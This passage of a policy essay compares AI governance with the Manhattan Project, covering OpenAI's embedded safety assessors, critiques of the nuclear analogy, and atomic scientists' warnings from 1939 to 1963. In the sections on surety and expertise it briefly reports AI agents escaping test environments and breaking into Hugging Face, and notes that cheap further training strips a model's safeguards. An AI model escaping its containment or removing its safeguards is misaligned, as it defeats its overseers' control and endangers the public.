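The restrictions on talking to staff are harder to defend. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a broken safety rule may not want OpenAI to arrange the meeting. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal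 Slack messages. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is one of the main reasons for having evaluators inside a company.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. But staff had already become more cautious after the company dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which, if true, limits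 how useful even generous access can be to an evaluator.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

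## The view that the comparison misleads

Many scholars of technology and nuclear policy think it is a mistake to look to the 1940s for guidance on AI, as people do when they want researchers to speak out, governments to step in or companies to reform themselves. Some object that AI and the bomb are too different, some that making the comparison means assuming that AI is dangerous, and some that it makes AI executives look grander than they are. The critics disagree about how dangerous AI is. Several think it will be harder to control than nuclear weapons, so they have more reason to worry than some of the people they criticise.

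### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a nuclear programme has points at which peaceful and military uses separate, but AI has none. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so the United States can offer nuclear help to countries that agree to do neither. But an AI system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

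Klyman and Piliero draw the line between civilian and military nuclear technology too sharply. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make more reactor fuel, and Lilienthal's group worried in 1946 that governments would convert civilian plants to military use. Still, civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI, so any plan to control only military models would fail. This is a small problem for plans that limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model, since these don't depend on what the model is for.

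In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) add that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could sort countries by whether they had exploded a bomb before 1967, but a treaty on AI would have to choose a level of capability and justify it. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, the case for a government project is also weaker, because there is no threshold to reach first. Supporters of a project would reject the premise, because they think superintelligence is such a threshold.

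Some critics say that AI, unlike a bomb, doesn't need scarce material. Klyman and Piliero disagree, because advanced chips are scarce too, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Even so, Baker concludes in a study that Hatz reviews that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance.

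The difference becomes much larger once training is over. A trained model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and Klyman and Piliero note that a little further training on dangerous material can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Finished models therefore cannot be tracked the way inspectors track plutonium. Controls on training, theft and release are still possible, and it becomes more urgent to apply them early.

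### Gibbons on surety

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a War on the Rocks article, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares how the owners of nuclear weapons and AI models safeguard them. Gibbons borrows the Pentagon's term "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Armed forces guard the weapons, and technical systems prevent unauthorized use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by getting their models to as many people as possible quickly. Gibbons accepts that they have shown some restraint. Anthropic, for instance, first shared Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group so that its members could repair weaknesses in their software.

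She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, their owners should treat them with the same care as nuclear weapons, but she is not sure that anyone can. Her main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI lost control of its agents during a test, before any sale. Besides keeping people out, as a lock on a warhead does, OpenAI had to keep its agents in.

Governments have not always met the nuclear standard either. In August 2007, American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about a day and a half. But the Air Force had a standard and dismissed or disciplined officers for failing to meet it.

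The difference Gibbons points out is a strong objection to relying on company reform alone, and it supports government control, because the firm that ought to hold back a model also profits from releasing it. She wants oversight of every developer, and suggests more secure testing, delays in releasing more capable models and strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

One practice from nuclear surety, sharing safety technology with a rival, might even transfer directly to AI. American experts shared knowledge of permissive action links, the coded locks on warheads, with the Soviet Union because each country was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Klyman and Piliero quote a former White House official, Jason Matheny, who wants an AI equivalent that the United States would be glad for its competitors to use. This could be difficult because, according to a study by Ding that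 Hatz describes, the more complex a safety technology is, the more closely the two sides' engineers must work together to share it, and the more secrets they risk giving away.

Gibbons is wary of treating surety as an argument for a government project, though someone could argue that the state already knows how to guard dangerous things. She begins her discussion of the Manhattan Project with Einstein, who said late in life that signing the letter to Roosevelt was his biggest regret. He told the chemist Linus Pauling that the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with the risks of AI, and a crash programme to build it faster would leave less time.

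### Five differences from 2019

Politicians who call for a new Manhattan Project hope to borrow the authority of the old one, along with the implication that they will succeed. That is the complaint of Martin and Halina (2019), in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They list five conditions that helped the original succeed and that they thought AI lacked:

1. Physicists had done most of the hard science before 1942.
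2. The technical problem was complicated but clear, and everyone could tell when they had solved it.
3. Refugees from Europe and wartime recruitment brought most of the experts together to work on one goal.
4. The state paid almost without limit.
5. Fear of Hitler made the work urgent.

The point about money is out of date. Martin and Halina put the cost of the bomb at about $30 billion in today's money and found no AI project close to it, but in March 2025 OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round. The point about people still counts against a government project, because many AI researchers would be appalled if the state took them from their jobs and put them in a remote laboratory under strict secrecy.

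It is less obvious how well the first two points have held up. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* agrees that physicists had worked out the essentials of the bomb by the summer of 1942, and that the rest was mainly engineering. AI researchers in 2019 had no such theory of intelligence and no agreed test for it, and they still have neither. But companies have since found that they can make models better at a wide range of tasks by paying for more training data and computing power, even without understanding why this works.

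Nobody has a similar recipe for making such models safe. Martin and Halina's first two points therefore now count more against a crash programme to make AI safe, such as the "San Francisco Project" that Salon proposed, than against one to build powerful AI. More money would probably speed up safety research. But unlike Groves, the director of a safety project would not know what the project had to produce.

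### Who counts as an expert

Comparing AI with the bomb can't show that AI is dangerous. Anyone who argues that AI could kill millions because it is like the bomb has assumed what a sceptic wants them to prove. The atomic scientists had much better evidence of the danger before they had built anything. By 1940 physicists knew roughly how much energy each fission releases, and from this they could work out that completely fissioning a kilogram of uranium-235 would release about as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT. No one can calculate from a model's size how much harm it could do.

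The public also has less evidence of the danger from AI than it had of the danger from atomic bombs. The bombings of August 1945 showed everyone that atomic bombs destroy cities. A *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, points out that AI has had no comparable event, and that the recent escapes from test environments did little damage and seem remote from most people's lives.

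In October 2026, an essay in Prospect criticised journalists for asking remarkably little about the basis for Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings and assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. The essay quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who is unhappy about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Journalists believe industry insiders too readily, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or treat them as the token sceptics. Bender wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the companies' power.

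This is a serious problem for the special-knowledge argument, which depends on the public having good reason to believe the builders. Coxon's work taught him how fast models improve, but a forecast that AI will kill everyone depends on questions his work did not teach him about, such as how an attack on a power grid would unfold and how governments would respond. The history of nuclear weapons is another reason for caution. *Strange Stability* (2026), a blog post about the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, describes Cold War experts who advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private.

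The usual reply is that researchers outside the companies share some of the concern. Prospect mentions earlier warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom worked for a frontier AI company. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of advanced AI leading to something as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. But nearly all the respondents were specialists in AI, so the survey does not provide the other kinds of expertise Bender asks for.

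Prospect accepts that AI already does harm and could help someone make a biological weapon. It objects to the focus on extinction, which Jack Stilgoe of University College London calls a "future fantasy" that distracts governments from the power that companies have now. The essay is less convincing when it claims that AI's real successes have come from models that do one thing well, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were more general.

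Two sceptics writing in Breakthrough Journal also doubt that AI will act on its own motives, but accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with it. They criticise a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for using extinction as its standard. The study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people.

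A danger on that scale is enough to justify warning the public, testing models before release and licensing the largest training runs. A worldwide ban on superintelligence needs more justification, because much of the case for it rests on the claim that people would lose control of the system altogether. The sceptics' objection is therefore strongest against the ban.

### The charge of flattery

Prospect accuses Silicon Valley of promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because only a genius could have made them. Oppenheimer is an ideal model for anyone who wants to be seen this way, since the public remembers him as both gifted and tormented. The comparison is also good advertising, because likening a product to an atomic bomb implies that it is powerful.

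In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”*, a column for the Chinese news group Caixin, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes a similar charge against the White House. He thinks its references to the Manhattan Project are meant to create urgency and drama but also to reassure. In his view, the solemn comparison to Los Alamos gives a cleaned-up picture of a danger that came out of the private sector. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies benefit when building AI is seen as a patriotic effort like the Manhattan Project, because anyone who wants to restrain them then appears to be undermining national security.

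These critics may be right about the motives, but a self-serving warning can still be true. Breakthrough Journal notes that some people take the developers' alarm as proof that the danger is real, while others take it as proof that the companies want an excuse to cut their enormous spending. We can't tell which from the alarm alone. A more useful test is whether an executive accepts limits that put his company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's agreement to let METR publish findings that Anthropic cannot veto is some evidence of sincerity, unlike the uranium rod in Altman's office.

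So the comparison's flattery of AI leaders is a good reason not to give their companies public money or freedom from regulation merely because those leaders resemble Oppenheimer. It is not an argument against government control, which most people who call the comparison flattering want.

Advocates of a treaty can also overstate the success of nuclear diplomacy. The *Foreign Affairs* article points out that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and that the cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs anyway. This doesn't mean an AI treaty would fail, but its supporters should probably expect to need pressure as well as inspectors.

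### Fifty-five comparisons

AI can be compared with many things besides the bomb. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, catalogued 55 analogies for AI in 2023 and described how they might influence regulation. Hatz cites Maas's work for comparisons with the invention of fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. The choice of analogy can settle much of an argument before anyone has given a reason, because a speaker who starts with fire will think of benefits and precautions, while one who starts with aliens will think of defence.

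Some critics of the atomic bomb comparison have suggested replacements. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, proposes a different nuclear comparison. It argues that AI is less like a sudden nuclear attack than like nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken the sky and cause crops to fail far from the war.

| Comparison | Why it might fit AI | What it suggests | Source |
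|---|---|---|---|
| The electrical grid | Private firms built it bit by bit, and its effects spread everywhere | Regulate as the technology grows | Martin and Halina |
| Nuclear winter | Damage spreads unpredictably through connected systems | Watch for gradual disruption as well as sudden attacks | CISAC |
| US–Soviet rules for ships at sea | Rivals cannot stop each other from having the technology | Agree on conduct, and give notice of large training runs | Klyman and Piliero |
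| Research on deadly germs | A laboratory could create something that harms people outside it | Require risk assessments before release | Klyman and Piliero |

Martin and Halina say that governments had to regulate electricity before it could work on a large scale, so even the grid comparison, reassuring as it sounds, gives governments a role. The other three comparisons do too, which means the case for government control doesn't depend on the Manhattan Project. The four comparisons offer less support for a government project or a world authority. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

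### What a loose comparison can still do

The best reply to the critics comes from Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, who argues that people can learn from nuclear history even where the technologies differ. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works on AI governance that drew explicitly on nuclear history, then added others from their reference lists. She left out those that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough detail, made no recommendations about AI, or only wanted to extend existing law to particular military uses. That left 43 works in four areas:

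- *The early years of a new technology.* Toby Ord found that Soviet spies obtained so much from Los Alamos that even a very secretive AI project could expect rivals to stay close behind. He concludes that developers can't leave safety research until just before they build the most powerful systems.
- *International security.* A model by Stafford and colleagues shows that spending more on safety can increase the danger, if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.
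- *International institutions and agreements.* Many authors consider an IAEA for AI, but most of them also stress its limits.
- *Safety rules at home.* Wasil and colleagues want developers to show that risks are below a set limit, as nuclear regulators require.

Hatz finds that these authors use nuclear history in three ways that don't depend on a close match with AI: as a source of concepts, as a warning about policies that fail, and as a precedent that makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made similar ones.

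Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* borrows concepts from the comparison. He thinks the AI race may be less like a prisoner's dilemma than like Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Chicken, a collision is the worst result for both, so a country that is sure its rival will race should swerve. But each country then has a reason to appear reckless so that the other gives way. Which game fits the AI race depends on what each government fears most, regardless of whether a chatbot resembles a warhead.

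Hatz's reply works best for concepts. For warnings, the two cases must be more alike than she allows. Ord's conclusion, for example, holds only if AI secrets leak about as easily as atomic ones did. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report may make it respectable to propose international control of chips, but it is not evidence that countries would agree to such control. Hatz's method also favours her conclusion, because she left out works that didn't engage with a nuclear case or draw recommendations from it, and so probably excluded many that found the comparison useless.

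Her defence is about policy, so it does not support claims about what individual AI researchers owe or whether they are guilty. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses Rhodes's history to explain why scientists made a weapon they feared, and finds that AI developers today give similar reasons. He concludes that someone will very probably build superintelligence if it is possible. He bases this prediction on a single case, and the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 are a reason to doubt it. Even if it is right, explaining why people do something dangerous neither excuses nor condemns them.

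A researcher's duty to warn comes from what she knows and doesn't depend on a comparison with the Manhattan Project. Guilt depends on what a person has done, and some of the atomic scientists felt guilty after Hiroshima because they had helped make the bomb that destroyed it. An AI researcher may be reckless today, but her critics would have to show that from the risks she is taking, not from the deaths the atomic bomb caused.

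## What the atomic scientists' warnings achieved

The atomic scientists' record can help a researcher planning a warning decide whom to tell, how early, and whether to act alone. Between 1939 and 1946 the scientists appealed to their colleagues, two heads of government, the Army's chain of command and finally the newspapers, with very uneven results.

### Keeping fission secret

In 1934 Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on a chain reaction driven by neutrons, and in 1936 he gave it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. When he applied, nobody knew of a reaction that would do what the patent described, and he planned to start looking with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, thinks he wanted officials to pay for his research.

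The interviewer, Katja Grace, was studying Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and made it safer. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, with a warning that nobody had separately vetted them. Grace couldn't tell whether Szilard took out the patent to ensure secrecy or to attract the military's attention, but she found that it did neither.

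Once fission was discovered, Leo Szilard had a real secret to keep. Early in 1939 he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark not to publish anything about chain reactions. They agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. On 22 April Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

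Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes, which may be too strong. Ord, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), points out that Enrico Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after learning of fission. Other physicists would probably have had the same idea soon without the French paper.

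Szilard had more success keeping later results secret. Fermi found that pure graphite would work well in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced them to rely on heavy water, but he adds that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in an American journal, which the Germans seem not to have noticed. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner agreed to hold back a letter on how to make what is now called plutonium, but German physicists had worked out the same idea by July.

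Grace judges that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning based on the odds at the time. His efforts may have made little actual difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

Wellerstein thinks Szilard's campaign mattered most because of the institutions it left behind. Physicists set up their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds, civilian officials took it over, and by 1943 it had become a system of military secrecy. Most of those involved expected the secrecy to end soon after the war. The Army later used these rules, which Szilard had helped create, against his own petition.

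### The letter to Roosevelt

Einstein and Szilard asked President Roosevelt, in a letter Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, to secure a supply of uranium and to help pay for experiments. They thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and need to be carried by boat. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took him the letter in October, and Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium.

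Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual account that Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein disagrees, because the committee Roosevelt set up in response only paid for experiments to find out whether reactors and bombs were feasible, and by about 1941 it had concluded that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort. He suspects that a similar committee would have appeared without the letter, since the Navy's research laboratory was already looking into fission. Ord estimates that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb up to the autumn of 1942, and more than a hundred times that over the next three years.

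The push for an American bomb came from Britain. In 1939 a French physicist, Francis Perrin, had estimated that a bomb would need many tonnes of uranium. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in England, estimated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only "something like a pound or two". They sent the government a secret memorandum, and a British committee, known as MAUD, worked out the details and sent its report to Washington in 1941. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, filed it away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied and convinced several leading scientists of the report's importance. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, then took control of the work from Briggs.

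Frisch and Peierls succeeded by producing a calculation that others could check, and Oliphant by visiting people who controlled budgets. The calculation was persuasive even though their figure was too low. The MAUD committee guessed that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much, and officials might have declined to build them if they had known this in 1941.

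### Bohr's approaches to Roosevelt and Churchill

Once Roosevelt was interested, he wanted only a small committee to handle policy. Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a serious mistake, because much of the best thinking on the subject came from them.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was famous enough to take his proposal to Roosevelt and Churchill. He had escaped from occupied Copenhagen in 1943 and joined the Manhattan Project as an adviser. He wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it and invite Soviet leaders to share in controlling it, because he expected an arms race if they found out for themselves. He reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. His meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly, but his meeting with Roosevelt that August seemed to go well.

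Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. But about three weeks after his friendly talk with Bohr, Roosevelt signed a note with Churchill at Hyde Park, New York. In it they rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities, in case he leaked secrets to the Russians. Roosevelt may have been humouring either Bohr or Churchill, and we don't know which.

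In hindsight, Bohr's plan would have done little harm, because Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project. Ord thinks it is still unclear whether the plan would have helped avoid the Cold War, or whether it was wise given what people knew in 1944.

Bush later made a similar case from a stronger position, inside the government. He pressed Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to plan for international control, and in September 1945 he warned Truman that a secret arms race could lead to "a very unhappy world". The following year the administration proposed international control, in the form that became the Baruch Plan. Bush could change what the United States proposed, but he had no more influence than Szilard over how the Soviet Union responded.

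### The Franck Report

By the spring of 1945 Szilard was trying to reach President Roosevelt again, but Roosevelt died before they could meet. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said the bomb had cost two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money.

On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Arthur Compton, who was responsible for the Chicago laboratory, briefed its staff the next day. Seven of them formed a committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, and finished their report on 11 June.

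Franck, Hughes and colleagues, in *The Franck Report* (1945), did not claim to be experts on world politics. They wrote as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which other people were unaware, and said this obliged them to speak. That is the special-knowledge argument, eleven weeks before the Los Alamos association made it. They then argued as follows:

1. America could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. Foreign physicists knew the basic science, and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium.
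2. Having more bombs than a rival would not make America safe, because the rival might attack first.
3. If an international agreement was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that it needed.
4. If no agreement was possible, an attack would start an arms race at once, and America would gain by delaying it while building up its lead.
5. So, on either view, the United States should not attack without warning.

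Franck's committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the Allied countries. If Japan still refused to surrender, America might use the bomb with the Allies' approval. The committee acknowledged that if the demonstration was delayed, the public might not pay for further research.

The Franck Report accurately predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in four. Its doubts that the first bombs would be enough to break Japan's resistance were less convincing, since Japan announced its surrender six days after Nagasaki, although the Soviet declaration of war makes it hard to say how much the bombs contributed. The report also included little about how many people would die if the war went on. Edward Teller raised a different objection in early July, suggesting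 that using the bomb might help people see how terrible it was and so make a later nuclear war less likely.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Compton passed it to Stimson's office with a covering note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Vaynman (2005) says it is unclear how much the administration ever discussed the report.

The Interim Committee asked its four scientific advisers, Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer, whether a demonstration could work. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), dated 16 June, they recommended telling Russia, France and China that the work was well advanced, but they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political or military questions. Officials could choose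 between two groups of distinguished physicists, and the group they had appointed agreed with them. The committee kept to its decision on 21 June.

Most people could not read the Franck Report until the *Bulletin* printed it in May 1946, with changes that the Army required. One passage had described the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and a censor changed "million" to "thousand".

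### The Chicago poll

Compton also wanted to know what the rest of the laboratory thought. In July he had its director, Farrington Daniels, put five options to the scientists, who voted by secret ballot. Daniels, in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945), reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
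| Stage a military demonstration in Japan, then give it another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Stage an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then give Japan another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

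Either side can cite a majority from the poll. The two options that allowed an attack on Japan from the start drew 61 per cent between them. But 72 per cent chose a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender, and only 15 per cent wanted to leave the matter to military judgement. How to interpret the poll depends on what a "military demonstration" is. A voter might have imagined a bomb on a naval base, while an official could say that Hiroshima was one, in which case Japan had three days to respond before the attack on Nagasaki. Compton told the Army that the most popular option was also his own preference.

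The surviving transcript dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. Ptak (2008) places the vote before the Trinity test, so Thursday 12 July is more likely. In that case, the voters did not know that the bomb worked. About a third of the eligible academic staff did not vote, and Daniels left out the Argonne laboratory.

### The Szilard petition

Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition. His version of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it, but Szilard wanted wider support and rewrote it. The new version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked that America use the bomb only if it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, Truman was to weigh the moral responsibilities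 first. Szilard dated this version 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, and 69 others signed it. They included the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner, several biologists, many junior chemists and research assistants, and a technician.

Few people on the project could have signed the petition, because most didn't know they were working on a bomb. A version spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the Army stopped it on the grounds that it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. Teller was supposed to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business using that kind of political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened.

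The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) says that General Groves insisted the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Nichols passed it to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. But Ord says the petition went to Byrnes, who opposed it. The museum's account is more likely to be correct, because the surviving copy is in the files of Stimson's aides. Ord may have confused the petition with Szilard's visit to Byrnes in the spring.

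Even if the scientists' warnings had reached Truman faster, they might have changed nothing. George Harrison, the Interim Committee's acting chairman, told Stimson in a telegram in the *Department of the Army Files* that he needed to know of any change in plans by 25 July. He called the bomb a "patient" and said it would be ready for the "final operation" in August. Truman would have had about a week to reconsider, while meeting Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam.

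Szilard did not expect the petition to succeed, but he wanted the scientists' opposition on record. When he sent the earlier version to other laboratories, he wrote in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that people condemned Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis, and that scientists who stayed silent about the bomb would have less excuse. The petition did put their opposition on record, but the signatories suffered for it. Also on July 4, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard. Officials later listed the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the dates when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation. According to the museum, few signatories continued to work on weapons after the war, because some could not get security clearance and others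 refused.

### The public campaign of 1945–46

After Hiroshima the scientists could say in public what they had been working on. At home, they campaigned mainly against a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945 with the War Department's support. It would have given a commission of soldiers and civilians control of all atomic energy. According to Garisto's *December 1945*, the bill carried penalties of up to ten years in prison for breaking its secrecy rules, and many physicists thought it endangered their entire discipline.

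May's committee at first allowed one day of hearings on the May–Johnson bill. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington, spoke to reporters and senators, and formed a national federation, now the Federation of American Scientists. Szilard told a Senate committee that dividing up information within the project had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He also said that spreading out American industry so that it could survive an atomic war would take ten years and $20 billion a year. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had backed the bill, but several legislators joined the scientists who opposed it, and Truman withdrew his support. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill, which Groves opposed as too weak on security, according to a history from Y-12, one of the wartime plants at Oak Ridge.

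On 1 August 1946 Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act. It put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of atomic energy, which was the scientists' clearest victory. But Congress had changed the bill in ways that went against much of what they wanted. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February, senators added a committee to represent the armed forces' views. The final Act allowed the death penalty for passing atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States, so its penalties were harsher than those the scientists had protested against. Although they had campaigned for free exchange of information, the Act also cut off most exchange with Britain, which had originally told the Americans that a bomb was practical.

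The new commission also disappointed some of its supporters. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes how Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, wrote furiously to the commission in 1948 because he thought it was afraid to upset the armed forces and the most conservative members of Congress. The commission continued to make bombs, so the scientists had changed who supervised the work but had not slowed it down.

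### Pugwash and the test ban

At the Pugwash Conferences, which Joseph Rotblat helped to found in 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in private, as individuals, and reported to their governments if they chose. Several were influential. Jerome Wiesner, for instance, attended the Moscow meeting in 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser weeks later.

Pugwash's supporters often credit it with a part in the treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. For years the negotiators had disagreed about how to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union suspected they would spy. In 1962 scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested their best-known technical idea, sealed automatic seismic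 stations that would reduce the number of visits needed. Khrushchev accepted some such stations in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty, which therefore did not need the stations.

The case that Pugwash achieved something depends on its having persuaded people. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts with Western scientists influenced Soviet thinking on a test ban. Others give more weight to the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the American and Soviet leaders, and to parents' fear of radioactive fallout in milk. These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed because private conversations leave little evidence.

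### What success depended on

| Effort | Aim | Channel | People reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Keep results from Germany | Appeals to colleagues | Most physicists he asked, but not Joliot-Curie | French team published; Fermi and Turner held back |
| Einstein–Szilard letter, 1939 | Official attention and money | Alexander Sachs | Roosevelt | A small committee |
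| Bohr's approaches, 1944 | Tell Moscow before using the bomb | Private meetings | Roosevelt and Churchill | Both refused |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Demonstrate the bomb first | Compton | Stimson's office | No change of plan |
| Chicago poll, July 1945 | Record staff opinion | Daniels and Compton | Army officials | No known effect |
| Szilard petition, July 1945 | Publish terms before any attack | Army chain of command | Groves and Stimson's assistant | Filed as secret |
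| Campaign against May–Johnson, 1945–46 | Civilian control and open science | Press and Congress | Legislators, public, Truman | Civilian control, strict secrecy |
| Pugwash, from 1957 | Contact across the Cold War | Private conferences | Government advisers | Disputed part in the 1963 treaty |

Some of the warnings failed because they came too late. Franck's committee began after the Interim Committee had decided, and Szilard finished his petition about a week before Harrison's deadline. But Bohr gave his warning more than a year before Hiroshima, and he failed too.

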